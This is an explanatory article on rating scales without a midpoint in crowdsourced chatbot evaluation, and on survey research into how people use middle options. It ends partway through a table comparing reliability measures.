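# Four-point rating scales without a neutral midpoint in crowdsourced judgements of chatbot responses

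## Rating scales, middle options and the four-point chatbot score

Researchers who build chatbots often pay people to talk to the bot and score it, because automatic measures are a poor guide to what people think of open-ended conversation. In one common set-up, a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks on a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk) chats with a bot for five or six turns, then gives the whole conversation a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The scale has no midpoint, so a worker who found the chat neither good nor bad has to choose 2 or 3.

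This set-up comes from *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, 2019; first circulated in 2018). The paper compares search strategies, which are procedures for picking one reply out of the many that a language model could produce. The worker and the bot each had a persona, a few lines of invented biography such as having two dogs or liking Mexico, and got to know each other in character. The researchers collected about 50 conversations per strategy and used the overall score to decide which strategy made for better conversations.

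Kulikov and colleagues chose four options to avoid a "catch-all" category, one that people pick for many unrelated reasons. On a scale of 1 to 5, a worker might give a 3 because they thought the chat was mediocre, liked the first half and hated the second, had no idea what to answer, or wanted to get on to the next paid task. The researcher can't tell from the score which reason applied. In support, Kulikov and colleagues cited a 2014 paper by Dev Dalal, Nathan Carter and Christopher Lake, *Middle response scale options are inappropriate for ideal point scales*, which deals with psychological questionnaires rather than scores for conversations.

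The same workers also went back through the chat and marked the good exchanges, then the bad ones. They could leave an exchange unmarked, which amounts to a neutral verdict, so only the rating of the whole conversation lacked a neutral option.

### Terms

A rating scale is an ordered set of options that a rater chooses from to score a response or a conversation. For example, "Score this chat from 1 to 4" uses a scale with four options. The midpoint is the middle option of a scale with an odd number of options, such as the 3 in "Score this chat from 1 to 5". A scale with an even number of options has no midpoint.

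The meaning of a midpoint depends on the ends of the scale. A bipolar scale runs from a negative pole to a positive one, for example from "very boring" to "very interesting", and its midpoint is neutral, meaning the chat was neither. A unipolar scale runs from none of a quality to a lot of it. If a worker rates how much they enjoyed a chat from "not at all" to "a lot", the midpoint is a moderate amount of enjoyment, which is not a neutral answer. Removing the midpoint of a bipolar scale therefore removes the neutral option, while removing it from a unipolar scale removes one of several degrees.

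A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement, such as "The chatbot stayed on topic", with a set of answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Likert's original middle answer was "undecided", but later questionnaires mostly use "neither agree nor disagree". Someone who is undecided has not made up their mind, while someone who neither agrees nor disagrees has settled on a position in between. The change in wording shows how easily a middle option can cover both meanings. Strictly, a Likert scale is the combined score from several such items, but chatbot researchers use the term for almost any question with ordered answers.

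Central tendency bias is the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. A worker who rates every chatbot 2 or 3 out of 4 shows this bias. Removing the midpoint doesn't eliminate it, because workers can still choose the two inner options.

In chatbot evaluation, "forced choice" means that a worker reads two bots' replies to the same message and must pick the better one, with no tie allowed. Survey researchers also use the term for an agreement scale with four options (strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree), because the respondent must lean one way. The tasks differ because a comparison requires the rater to judge two responses against each other, whereas a four-point score rates one response, so two bots can both get a 3. "Scale without a midpoint" is therefore the safer name for the four-point score.

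### What raters saw in three studies

Kulikov and colleagues call their item "Overall score", give it values from 1 to 4, and also describe it as a star rating. Stars run from few to many, so the item is closest to a unipolar scale. But a general verdict on quality can equally well be read as running from bad to good, in which case the missing middle option would have been neutral. No option means "too much", since 4 is the best score.

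The four-point score became more widely known through ConvAI2, a chatbot contest held with the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and described in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019). After a chat of four to six turns, Mechanical Turk workers answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale of 1 to 4. The organisers gathered 100 evaluations per bot, and the average decided the grand prize of $20,000 in Mechanical Turk funding. The question is unipolar because it concerns an amount of enjoyment, with no "too much" end.

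Volunteers also chatted with the contest's bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram and scored them out of 5. The volunteers were unpaid, and many of their chats were senseless or offensive. One conversation that consisted largely of the human typing "Bye" earned 5 out of 5. The organisers discarded the volunteer scores. Even if they had kept them, the scores would not have allowed a fair comparison of four-point and five-point scales, because different raters used each scale.

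*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) has the fullest set of wordings. See and colleagues tested 28 versions of a chatbot, each with more than 100 crowdworkers, and asked eight questions about the quality of each six-turn chat after it ended. In a blog post on the study, See notes that the enjoyment question had exactly the same wording as ConvAI2's, so the four labels in the first row below are the most likely ones for the contest too. The table lists the study's questions and labels, with the score for each answer.

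| Aspect | Type | Question | Options and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | Unipolar | How much did you enjoy talking to this user? | 1 = Not at all; 2 = A little; 3 = Somewhat; 4 = A lot |
| Interestingness | Bipolar | How interesting or boring did you find this conversation? | 1 = Very boring; 2 = A little boring; 3 = A little interesting; 4 = Very interesting |
| Inquisitiveness | Unipolar, with a "too much" option | How much did the user try to get to know you? | 1 = Didn't ask about me at all; 2 = Asked about me some; 3 = Asked about me a good amount; 4 = Asked about me too much |
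| Listening | Bipolar | How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said? | 1 = Always ignored what I said; 2 = Mostly ignored what I said; 3 = Mostly paid attention to what I said; 4 = Always paid attention to what I said |
| Avoiding repetition | Unipolar, three points | How repetitive was this user? | 1 = Repeated themselves over and over; 2 = Sometimes said the same thing twice; 3 = Always said something new |
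| Fluency | Bipolar | How naturally did this user speak English? | 1 = Very unnatural; 2 = Mostly unnatural; 3 = Mostly natural; 4 = Very natural |
| Making sense | Unipolar | How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense? | 1 = Never made any sense; 2 = Most responses didn't make sense; 3 = Some responses didn't make sense; 4 = Everything made perfect sense |
| Humanness | Bipolar | Do you think this user is a bot or a human? | 1 = Definitely a bot; 2 = Probably a bot; 3 = Probably a human; 4 = Definitely a human |

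Omitting the midpoint affects these questions differently. In the interestingness question, the missing option would be "neither boring nor interesting". In the humanness question, it would be "I can't tell", which describes the rater's knowledge rather than the bot. A worker who can't tell must guess, and the guess looks like a weak belief. The enjoyment question still offers a roughly moderate answer, since "somewhat" is close to where a midpoint would be.

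The inquisitiveness question is the only one with an option for excess, and its best score is 3. An average of 3 can occur when all the workers thought the bot asked a good amount about them, or when half thought it asked too little and half thought it asked too much.

Repetition is the exception to the four-point scale. See and colleagues gave it three options, with "Sometimes said the same thing twice" in the middle, because they found that this made the instructions clearer. Workers can check that label against the chat, so they are less likely to choose it just because they are undecided.

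### From options to numbers

In all three studies, the researchers converted the answers to numbers and averaged them after correcting for rater bias, the tendency of some raters to score consistently higher or lower than others. Kulikov and colleagues devised the correction, and the other two teams adopted it. In their model, the score a worker gives a bot is a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean M + B, where M is the bot's quality and B is how generous or harsh the worker is. The researchers assume in advance that a bot's average could lie anywhere between 1 and 4 and that a worker's B is probably near zero. They then fit the model to all the scores at once to estimate M for each bot with the workers' biases removed.

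Because the model puts the options at equal distances, a bot that moves its users from mild boredom to mild interest gains relatively less on a scale without a midpoint, even though the change in opinion is the same. On a bipolar scale numbered 1 to 5, "a little boring" is 2 and "a little interesting" is 4, two steps apart, or half the length of the scale. On the four-point version they are 2 and 3, one step apart, or a third of its length. Correcting for generous and harsh raters does not solve the catch-all problem either, since the correction shifts a worker's scores up or down without distinguishing the reasons behind them.

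### Other formats in use

Besides the three-point repetition question, researchers have scored single chatbot replies on a six-point scale, which also has no midpoint. Seven-point scales are common in survey research. Some evaluators let raters place a reply anywhere from 0 to 100, while others drop scores and show raters two conversations or two replies side by side. See and colleagues also used side-by-side comparison in a follow-up on interestingness. Workers read two conversations, chose the more interesting speaker and typed a short reason, and they could not choose a tie.

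Five-point scales remain a familiar default. In Amazon's first Alexa Prize contest for conversational bots, Amazon employees and ordinary users gave scores from 1 to 5. A more recent example is *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing chatbots in which one program plays the user, an AI judge scores the conversation, and another program rewrites the scoring criteria between rounds. To check the judge, three people scored conversations drawn from 40 pairings of a user profile with a task. They used the same criteria as the judge, such as whether the bot kept making progress on the task, and both scored each criterion from 1 to 5, with 5 as the ideal.

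A 3 in that study differs somewhat from the 3 that Kulikov and colleagues wanted to avoid. Raters had written scoring guidance that changed from round to round, so the same conduct could in principle get a 3 in one round and a 2 in the next. Whether raters use a middle option as a catch-all may depend on how specific its description is, as well as on its position.

### Better judgements or different ones

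On a four-point scale, a worker who would have picked 3 out of 5 has to choose 2 or 3. If the worker had a slight preference and would have used the midpoint to avoid the effort of expressing it, forcing a choice reveals that preference. If the worker found the chat average or had no opinion, the choice depends on something else, perhaps politeness towards the bot or chance, and the score contains an error that a midpoint would have prevented.

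A middle option can become a catch-all category, which is a reason to distrust it. But this doesn't establish how raters would answer without it, or whether those answers would be more useful. If removing the middle option produces better judgements of chatbots, rather than just different ones, raters should agree more with one another, or researchers should need fewer conversations to tell a good bot from a worse one.

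## Theories of how people use a middle option

Survey researchers have two theories that could explain why a worker might give a chat 3 out of 5. In one, the midpoint attracts people who could take a side but don't make the effort. In the other, some people hold a middling view and need a middle option to report it. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) describes a disagreement between scholars who think midpoints give people "easy outs" and scholars who think researchers need them to measure opinions accurately.

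### Satisficing

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick developed the effort theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). He borrowed the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for settling on a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

Answering a survey question carefully takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches their memory for anything relevant, combines what they find into one judgement, and matches that judgement to an option. A worker giving a chat an overall score has to decide what "overall" covers (whether the bot was fun, whether it made sense, whether it stayed in character), think back over five or more exchanges, weigh the good ones against the bad, and find the number that fits.

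Krosnick describes two ways people shorten this process. In weak satisficing, they go through all the steps carelessly. A worker might recall only the last exchange and score that. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the weighing altogether and pick an option that will look reasonable. Both are more likely when the question is hard, or when the respondent is less able or less motivated to think it through. Motivation is the obvious worry with crowdworkers, who are paid by the task and earn the same for a careless score as for a considered one. The question can also be hard, because although six short exchanges are easy to remember, a chat that was funny, repetitive and slightly incoherent is difficult to turn into a single number.

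A midpoint suits some raters because they can choose it without knowing which side they are on. It also looks like a considered answer and is hard to call wrong.

Satisficing is hard to detect from a rating. *Cascading Biases* (2022) studied it in people who write multiple-choice questions about a text, and treated little time spent relative to the length of the text, short questions and few keystrokes as signs of it. A worker who clicks on a number from 1 to 4 writes nothing, so the researcher can use only the time taken.

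Satisficing theory supports removing the midpoint only for weak satisficers, who have some impression of the chat and may report it if there is no midpoint. Strong satisficers have formed no impression, so they will find another effortless answer, such as giving every chat a 3 or choosing at random. Other changes to the task target workers' effort directly. Kulikov and colleagues ask for the overall score before the marks for good and bad exchanges. If workers marked the exchanges first, they would have to look back over the chat before scoring it. See and colleagues asked workers to choose the more interesting of two speakers and warned that anyone who gave no reason for the choice might have their work rejected.

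### Judgements that are truly in the middle

Suppose a worker takes all four steps with care and judges the chat mediocre, because the bot's replies made sense but none was interesting. A four-point scale has no accurate answer for this worker.

The harm depends on which rating such workers choose. If they split evenly between 2 and 3, their errors mostly cancel out in the average but add noise, so the researcher needs more conversations to detect a difference between two bots. If most of them pick 3, perhaps because it feels kinder, mediocre bots look better than they are, and collecting more conversations won't correct the bias.

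Under the two theories, removing the midpoint helps most when raters are lazy but have some opinion, and does most harm when they are careful. Many researchers screen out careless workers, which weakens the case for removing the midpoint. Krosnick's own later work with O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues also weakens that case, since they found less random error in answers to agree/disagree questions when people had a middle option.

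Both theories can be true, of different people or of one person answering different questions. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2025) built a statistical model on that assumption. It estimates the probability that each middle answer was meant as a neutral position rather than a way of declining to answer. It also estimates how prone each person is to declining and how likely each question is to make people decline. They tried the model on simulated data and on a personality questionnaire. Estimating a person's tendency to decline requires several answers from that person, so a worker who scores one chat once doesn't provide enough data.

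### Two models of agreeing with a statement

Kulikov and colleagues cited Dalal, Carter and Lake (2013), *Middle Response Scale Options are Inappropriate for Ideal Point Scales*, for their four-point scale. (The *Journal of Business and Psychology* published the paper online in September 2013 and in print in 2014.) Dalal, Carter and Lake argue instead that the need for a midpoint depends on what kind of statements a questionnaire contains. They base this argument on two models of how people respond to a statement about themselves.

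In a dominance model, the more of a trait someone has, the more likely they are to agree. School tests work this way, since a stronger pupil has a better chance on every question. Take the statement "I love going to parties", and put people on a line from −3 (always prefers to be alone) to +3 (always prefers parties). If the statement sits at 1 on the line, a simple dominance model gives

chance of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − t)),

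where t is the person's position. The chance rises all the way along the line and never comes down again.

In an ideal point model, people agree with statements close to their own position and disagree with those far from it in either direction. Dalal and colleagues give the example "Although I like going to parties, I also enjoy time alone". Someone who dislikes parties and someone who dislikes being alone both disagree with it, but for opposite reasons. The psychologists call these disagreeing "from below" and "from above".

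The standard ideal point model, which James Roberts and colleagues published in 2000 as the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model (GGUM), builds this in by giving every visible option two hidden versions. With two options, agree and disagree, there are four hidden answers. If d is the person's position minus the statement's, and the zone of agreement has a typical width, their relative weights might be:

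- disagree from below: 1
- agree from below: e^(d + 2)
- agree from above: e^(2d + 2)
- disagree from above: e^(3d)

The chance of agreeing is the sum of the two "agree" weights divided by the sum of all four. For someone whose position matches the statement's, d is 0 and the weights are 1, 7.4, 7.4 and 1, so the chance is 88%. For someone at +3, the weight for disagreeing from above is about 8,100 out of a total of 11,200, so they will probably disagree. The table shows both models for three invented people, with the second statement at 0 on the line.

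| Person | Position | Chance of agreeing with "I love going to parties" (dominance) | Chance of agreeing with "Although I like going to parties, I also enjoy time alone" (ideal point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers to be alone | −3 | 2% | 28% |
| Likes both equally | 0 | 27% | 88% |
| Always prefers parties | +3 | 88% | 28% |

Rensis Likert's method of adding up the answers only works with statements of the dominance type, as Likert knew. In 1934 he and his colleagues gave an example it couldn't handle, from a questionnaire on attitudes to war: "Compulsory military training in all countries should be reduced but not eliminated". They could not tell whether to score strong agreement as 1 or 5, so they left such moderate statements out. Louis Thurstone's earlier method, from the 1920s, included them. In the more recent *Developing Ideal Intermediate Personality Items for the Ideal Point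 Model*, students and Mechanical Turk workers answered personality questionnaires that included moderate statements, and their answers fitted an ideal point model but not a dominance model.

Likert's questionnaires contain only strong statements, so a neutral person shows this by repeatedly choosing the midpoint. In Thurstone's, a neutral person doesn't need a midpoint because they can agree with the moderate statements and reject the strong ones on both sides. A midpoint's meaning is also unclear in the GGUM. A fifth option would add two more hidden answers, "neither agree nor disagree from below" and "neither agree nor disagree from above", and Dalal and colleagues find it hard to imagine a person and a statement for which either would be the natural answer.

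### The abortion-attitude study

To test the argument, Dalal and colleagues used a questionnaire on abortion that Roberts and colleagues had written to cover the whole range of opinion. Its statements run from "Abortion is unacceptable under any circumstances" to "Abortion should be legal under any circumstances", with moderate ones such as "My feelings about abortion are very mixed" in between. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that answers to it fit the GGUM well. Dalal and colleagues used 19 of its 20 statements, dropping one because of a typing error.

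Three groups of students at the same university answered it in successive semesters. The first group (800 students) had four options: strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. The second (797) had a fifth option, "neither agree nor disagree", in the middle. The third (668) had six options, with "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree" in the middle. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random.

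They then fitted the GGUM to each group's answers and measured how far its predictions were from the real answers. Their measure is a chi-square statistic divided by its degrees of freedom and adjusted to a sample of 3,000, so that groups of different sizes are comparable. Lower values are better, and a value under 3 counts as a good fit for a single statement. They also computed it for pairs and triples of statements to test whether the model captures patterns across several answers. The table gives the number of statements, pairs or triples in each range, with the mean and standard deviation (SD).

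| Options | Unit | Under 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–7 | Over 7 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Single statements | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Four | Pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 16.57 | 9.60 |
| Four | Triples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 13.82 | 3.23 |
| Five | Single statements | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.55 | 3.58 |
| Five | Pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 19.25 | 7.08 |
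| Five | Triples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18.62 | 4.31 |
| Six | Single statements | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Six | Pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7.46 | 3.82 |
| Six | Triples | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6.92 | 3.80 |

The model fitted 18 of the 19 single statements with four options and all 19 with six options, but only 6 with five options. Group size did not explain the poorer fit with five options, since the researchers got the same result when they randomly cut the two larger groups to 668.

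The four-option scale does less well on the pairs and triples. Its mean for pairs, 16.57, is much nearer to the five-option figure than to the six-option one. Researchers interpret these numbers only by comparing groups, because they also vary with the sample and the length of the questionnaire, but the comparison favours six options by a wide margin. Dalal and colleagues recommend six because the fit is better and more options give more precise measurements.

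The lack of random assignment is a weakness. The researchers reply that a difference between the students is an unlikely explanation because both groups with an even number of options fitted well. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out something unusual about the one semester in which students had five options.

For the statement "Abortion should be legal under any circumstances", the model predicted that students mildly in favour of abortion would be the most likely to pick "neither agree nor disagree". Instead, students with neutral attitudes picked it most, which is how Likert meant people to use a midpoint. There was also a small second rise among students mildly in favour, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that different groups chose the option for different reasons. If students had used the midpoint only as a dumping ground, its use wouldn't have peaked at neutral. These attitude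 estimates are only a rough guide because they come from a model that fitted the five-option data badly, but they suggest that much of the misfit came from students who used the option sensibly in a way the model doesn't allow for.

The study measures only how well a model fits. The researchers did not ask students why they chose the midpoint, or check whether scores from the four-option questionnaire predicted anything better. They list indifference and weak attitudes as other possible explanations, and say that the amount of misfit may vary between questionnaires. They also suspect that a middle option fits worst where people hold strong views, as many do about abortion but few do about a six-turn chat with a bot.

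### Whether the citation fits a chatbot score

Kulikov and colleagues cited Dalal and colleagues for one claim, that a four-point scale avoids a "catch-all" category. Dalal and colleagues do write that a midpoint "may only serve as a catch-all category" for people who are unsure how to respond, and their review of earlier research includes studies in which people used the midpoint as a default or to avoid revealing their opinion. But those studies used dominance questionnaires, for which Dalal and colleagues recommend keeping the midpoint. They call an odd number of options "most appropriate" for Likert-type scales, because neutral people may otherwise have to misrepresent themselves. They recommend leaving out the midpoint only for ideal point questionnaires.

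"How good was this chat?" is a dominance question, meaning that the better the worker thinks the chat was, the higher the score. Nobody gives a 1 because the chat was too good. Kulikov and colleagues assume the same when they correct for generous and harsh workers, since the expected score in their correction always rises with the bot's quality. The paper they cite supports their worry about middle options, but by its reasoning their overall score should have had a midpoint.

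Some qualities of a chatbot, such as how often it asks questions, have a best amount, with too little and too much both bad. See and colleagues built versions of their bot that asked questions in anywhere from 2% to more than 99% of their replies, and workers most enjoyed the version at about 66%. Its average enjoyment on the 1 to 4 scale was 3.07, against 2.84 to 2.94 for the others, and with about 100 workers per version the gap could be partly due to chance. Enjoyment varied more with specificity, meaning how many rare words a bot uses. As See and colleagues raised it from very generic to very specific, average enjoyment rose from 2.43 to 2.99 and then fell to 2.40, partly because the settings at both ends often produced garbled text.

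In these curves, enjoyment peaks at a moderate amount of question-asking, but a worker's score still rises with their enjoyment, so a dominance model fits the score. An ideal point model would fit if workers had to agree or disagree with a statement about the amount itself, such as "The bot asked the right number of questions", since they could disagree either because it asked too few or because it asked too many. Dalal and colleagues' argument against a midpoint applies to a statement like that, although a researcher who wanted to improve the bot would still need to know why a worker disagreed.

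On a scale from "far too few" to "far too many", the middle option, "about right", is the best score a bot can get, and removing it would force workers to report a fault where they saw none. See and colleagues' inquisitiveness question is a compromise, with one option for asking too much and two for asking too little. Few workers chose the option for asking too much. Even for the bot that asked a question in nearly every reply, only 11.9% did, although that bot had the lowest enjoyment score of the six versions. People may be reluctant to complain about a bot that asks about them, or may enjoy a chat less without knowing why.

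### Gathering on 2 and 3

Removing the midpoint may not eliminate central tendency bias, because that bias and satisficing have different causes. Satisficers choose the midpoint to avoid deciding which side they are on. Workers who dislike extreme answers may already know which side they are on, and on a four-point scale they can keep to 2 and 3. In a survey experiment on political views in six countries, Züll and Scholz (2016, *10 points versus 11 points?*) found that people without a midpoint tended to choose the two options next to where it would have been.

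The opposing evidence depends partly on how central tendency is defined. *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias* (1998), which compared managers from East Asia with managers from the United States, Germany and Britain, reports that even-numbered scales reduced central tendency, which it defines as the likelihood of choosing the midpoint. Under that definition, removing the midpoint would almost inevitably reduce central tendency, even if everyone who would have chosen it moved only to the next option.

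Researchers can check for this kind of crowding in their own data. If every worker chose 2 or 3, the standard deviation of the scores would be at most 0.5. In See and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the enjoyment scores was at least 0.86 for every version of the bot, so many workers used 1 and 4.

Correcting for generous and harsh raters doesn't help with individual workers who avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose one worker gives bad bots 2 and good bots 3, while another gives them 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, so the correction leaves the cautious worker's scores squeezed together. The wording of the end options probably matters more. In See and colleagues' listening question, option 1 is "Always ignored what I said", which a worker can't honestly choose if the bot gave even one relevant reply.

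## Survey experiments that offer or withhold the middle option

Survey researchers have tested middle options since at least the 1940s, mostly with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of a question and compare the answers. One half might be asked whether the US gives too much, too little or the right amount of foreign aid, while the other half is offered only "too much" and "too little". Because the split is random, the halves should hold much the same opinions, so any difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the question.

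Suppose researchers offer the middle option to half of the respondents, and 48% of that half say "too much", 32% say "too little" and 20% say "the right amount". The other half, without the middle option, split 60% to 40% between "too much" and "too little". The researchers then know that withholding the middle option added 12 points to "too much" and 8 to "too little". They can't tell which people account for the shift, because nobody answered both versions.

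The figures also don't show why it happened. Sturgis and colleagues, in *Middle alternatives revisited*, point out that opposite explanations fit such figures equally well. The 20% may really have been in the middle, they may have been satisficing, or they may have been any mixture of the two, and the totals would be the same.

Kalton and Schuman (1982) write in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that split-ballot research on opinions "usually fails to identify which is the best question form", because it compares two sets of answers with each other. Researchers can sometimes check electoral records to find out whether people misreported voting, but there is no record of what someone thinks about foreign aid. To learn which version of an opinion question is better, they need some further measure of the quality of the answers.

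### Where the middle answers go

When a scale has no midpoint, people who would have chosen it can divide between the two sides, lean mostly to one side, or scatter across the scale, including its ends. The table shows each pattern for 100 invented workers who rate how interesting a chat was. It separates an even split from a split in proportion to the size of each side, because the two have different effects.

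| Pattern | Very boring | A little boring | Neither | A little interesting | Very interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a midpoint | 8 | 24 | 20 | 36 | 12 |
| Split in proportion | 8 | 32 | – | 48 | 12 |
| Split evenly | 8 | 34 | – | 46 | 12 |
| Lean to the positive side | 8 | 29 | – | 51 | 12 |
| Scatter over all four options | 13 | 29 | – | 41 | 17 |

With the midpoint, 48 workers favoured "interesting" and 32 favoured the opposite side, a ratio of three to two. Splitting the midpoint workers in proportion keeps that ratio, at 60 to 40. Splitting them evenly narrows it to 58 to 42, and a positive lean among them widens it to 63 to 37. Scattering them also gives 58 to 42, but it raises the number of workers at the ends of the scale from 20 to 30.

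Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman found the proportional pattern in experiments published in 1980. They asked Americans whether they were on the left or right politically or "middle of the road", whether marijuana laws should become stricter, less strict or stay the same, and whether foreign aid was too much, too little or the right amount. According to Kalton and Schuman, offering the middle option raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra answers came from both sides in proportion to their size, as they had in earlier experiments with three options, so the balance of opinion stayed the same. Ayidiya and McClendon got similar results in 1990 when they repeated the experiments by post.

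Other experiments soon contradicted this. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, ran six split-ballot tests, in which offering the middle option raised its share by 15 to 49 points. In two of the three tests that used three-point scales, the middle option drew disproportionately from one side. George Bishop also found in 1987 that a middle option changed the balance among the other answers. In both sets of experiments, the links between people's opinions and their backgrounds also changed, though only slightly and in no consistent direction. Researchers could not have predicted from these results which side of a new question would gain from removing the midpoint.

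Some studies report a lean towards the favourable side. The market researchers Worcester and Burns found in 1975 that a four-point scale pushed answers towards its positive end. More recently, Lewis and Sauro of MeasuringU, a consultancy that studies how people use websites and products, ran the study reported in *Does Removing the Neutral Response Option Affect Rating Behavior?* In February 2023, they asked 200 members of a US survey panel to recall an easy experience (their latest purchase on Amazon) and a harder one (working out the full cost of a mobile phone plan). Each person rated one experience on scales with a midpoint and the other on scales without one, and the researchers randomised which came first and which scales went with which experience. The questions covered ease, usefulness and how likely the person was to recommend the product.

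Ratings were slightly higher without a midpoint. Lewis and Sauro combined this experiment with an earlier one of theirs and estimate the shift at about 1.5% of the length of the scale. The share of people giving the top score rose by about 3 percentage points. Only 2 of their 32 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Over 90% of the participants hadn't noticed any difference between the scales. The largest rise was on the question about recommending the product, the only clearly unipolar question. The experiment is too small to establish that removing the midpoint raises ratings, but it makes a large rise unlikely for everyday consumer experiences.

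The lean can also go the other way. In *One size doesn't fit all*, Johns (2005) examined who chose the midpoint on the British Election Study's agree-or-disagree statements and how they answered without it. Some had no basis for choosing between agreement and disagreement. Others, whom he calls a "silent minority", chose the midpoint to avoid admitting an unpopular opinion. Without the midpoint, the second group's answers move towards the unpopular side and become more honest.

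### Following the same people

Researchers can see how each person's answers change if they ask the same people both versions. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024) did this in *Neither agree nor disagree*, using data that the OECD had collected online in 2015 while testing questionnaires for its survey of adult skills. The experiment used 12 personality scales with 108 statements in all, on traits such as conscientiousness, impulsivity and honesty. One version had five options, from "strongly disagree" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly agree", and the other omitted the middle one.

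In the first phase, 2,970 people in the United States and Britain each saw one version, as in an ordinary split ballot. In the second, 1,606 Americans answered both versions of some of the scales, in random order. All were members of commercial survey panels and were paid to take part, so they resemble crowdworkers more than the people interviewed in the 1970s and 1980s did.

More than 90% of the people who had chosen the midpoint picked one of the two inner options, "disagree" or "agree", on the four-point version, and the rest picked an end. This would be expected if most of them held moderate views. Someone picking at random from the four options would choose an end half the time, so even if every move to the ends came from random picking, it would account for at most about a fifth of the midpoint answers. But people who always click near the middle would also move to an inner option,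 so the figure doesn't rule out that kind of low-effort answering.

In general, the more one-sided the answers to a scale were, the more one-sided the moves from its midpoint were. On the self-efficacy questionnaire, which measures confidence in one's own ability, most people agreed with the statements, and most of those who had chosen the midpoint also moved to "agree". This pattern would appear if people at the midpoint split in the same proportions as everyone else, or if unsure people went along with the typical answer, perhaps because it sounds better. If workers behave the same way when they score chats, most of the former 3s will become positive ratings for a bot that most workers like and negative ratings for a bot that most dislike.

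People asked the same question again soon after may remember their first answer and try to be consistent, which would make the moves look more orderly than they are. Kankaraš and Capecchi also removed people who finished in under six minutes (the typical time was 20), gave too many careless answers or failed checks such as a statement about flying to the International Space Station. The results therefore describe fairly attentive respondents and leave out many careless people, who are the most likely to use a midpoint as a way out.

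A few midpoint answers come from people who would otherwise have said "don't know". Fewer people say "don't know" in interviews that offer a middle option, but Sturgis and colleagues note that the difference in Presser and Schuman's experiments averaged only 2 percentage points and was not statistically significant. In *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, Wetzelhütter (2020) offered or withheld a midpoint and a "don't know" option in an online survey of 1,282 people about student participation, and concluded that people who choose "don't know" don't necessarily have a neutral opinion. Chatbot scoring forms such as Kulikov and colleagues' offer neither option.

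### Reliability and validity

Survey researchers mostly use two measures to judge whether answers get better or worse without the midpoint. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers match when they answer the same question again. Criterion validity is how well the answers correlate with something outside the question that they should predict, such as whether people who praise a political party then vote for it.

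Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, explain how the two are connected. They treat each answer as the sum of a person's true opinion and a random error:

answer = true opinion + error

reliability = variance of true opinions / variance of answers

If the variance of true opinions is 0.64 and errors add 0.36, reliability is 0.64. The answers' correlation with any other variable then can't exceed 0.8, the square root of 0.64. An unreliable question therefore can't predict anything well, though a reliable one may still measure the wrong thing.

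Repeating a question once isn't enough to measure reliability, since someone who gives a different answer may have changed their mind. A third interview solves the problem. Suppose opinions drift gradually, so that an opinion at the third interview depends on the first only through the second, and suppose that reliability stays the same. Then

reliability = (r12 × r23) / r13

where r12 is the correlation between answers at the first and second interviews, and so on. If r12 and r23 are both 0.54 and r13 is 0.486, reliability is 0.6, and the remaining difference between the interviews is real change.

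Alwin and Krosnick estimated reliability for 96 attitude questions from five American surveys that had interviewed the same people three times. Questions with more options tended to be more reliable, with important exceptions. Questions with more of their options labelled in words were also more reliable, while offering "don't know" made no difference. Alwin and Krosnick warn that questions with different numbers of options also dealt with different topics, and topic affected reliability.

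Alwin later compared scales of two to seven options. As Sturgis and colleagues summarise his results, three-point scales were significantly less reliable than two-point scales, which Alwin attributed to the ambiguity of the added midpoint. Four- and five-point scales were about equally reliable, and seven-point scales were the least reliable. The drop from two options to three supports the distrust of middle options that led Kulikov and colleagues to use a four-point scale, but they were choosing between four and five points, where Alwin's results don't show a clear advantage for leaving out the midpoint.

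O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues analysed an experiment in the 1992 Eurobarometer, a regular survey of public opinion in European countries. The experiment avoids the problem of mixed topics because it varied the middle option on the same statements about science and technology. Offering a midpoint reduced random error, and so raised reliability, without changing validity. It also had no effect on acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content, which weakens the idea that removing a midpoint makes people answer more thoughtfully in general. The researchers recommend including a middle option.

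Kankaraš and Capecchi found a small difference in the same direction. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and shows how consistently people answer the different statements on one scale. They also calculated how much of the variation in answers a single underlying trait could explain. The table gives the averages for the 12 scales.

| Measure | Who answered | Five options | Four options |
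|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | Different people | 0.83 | 0.82 |
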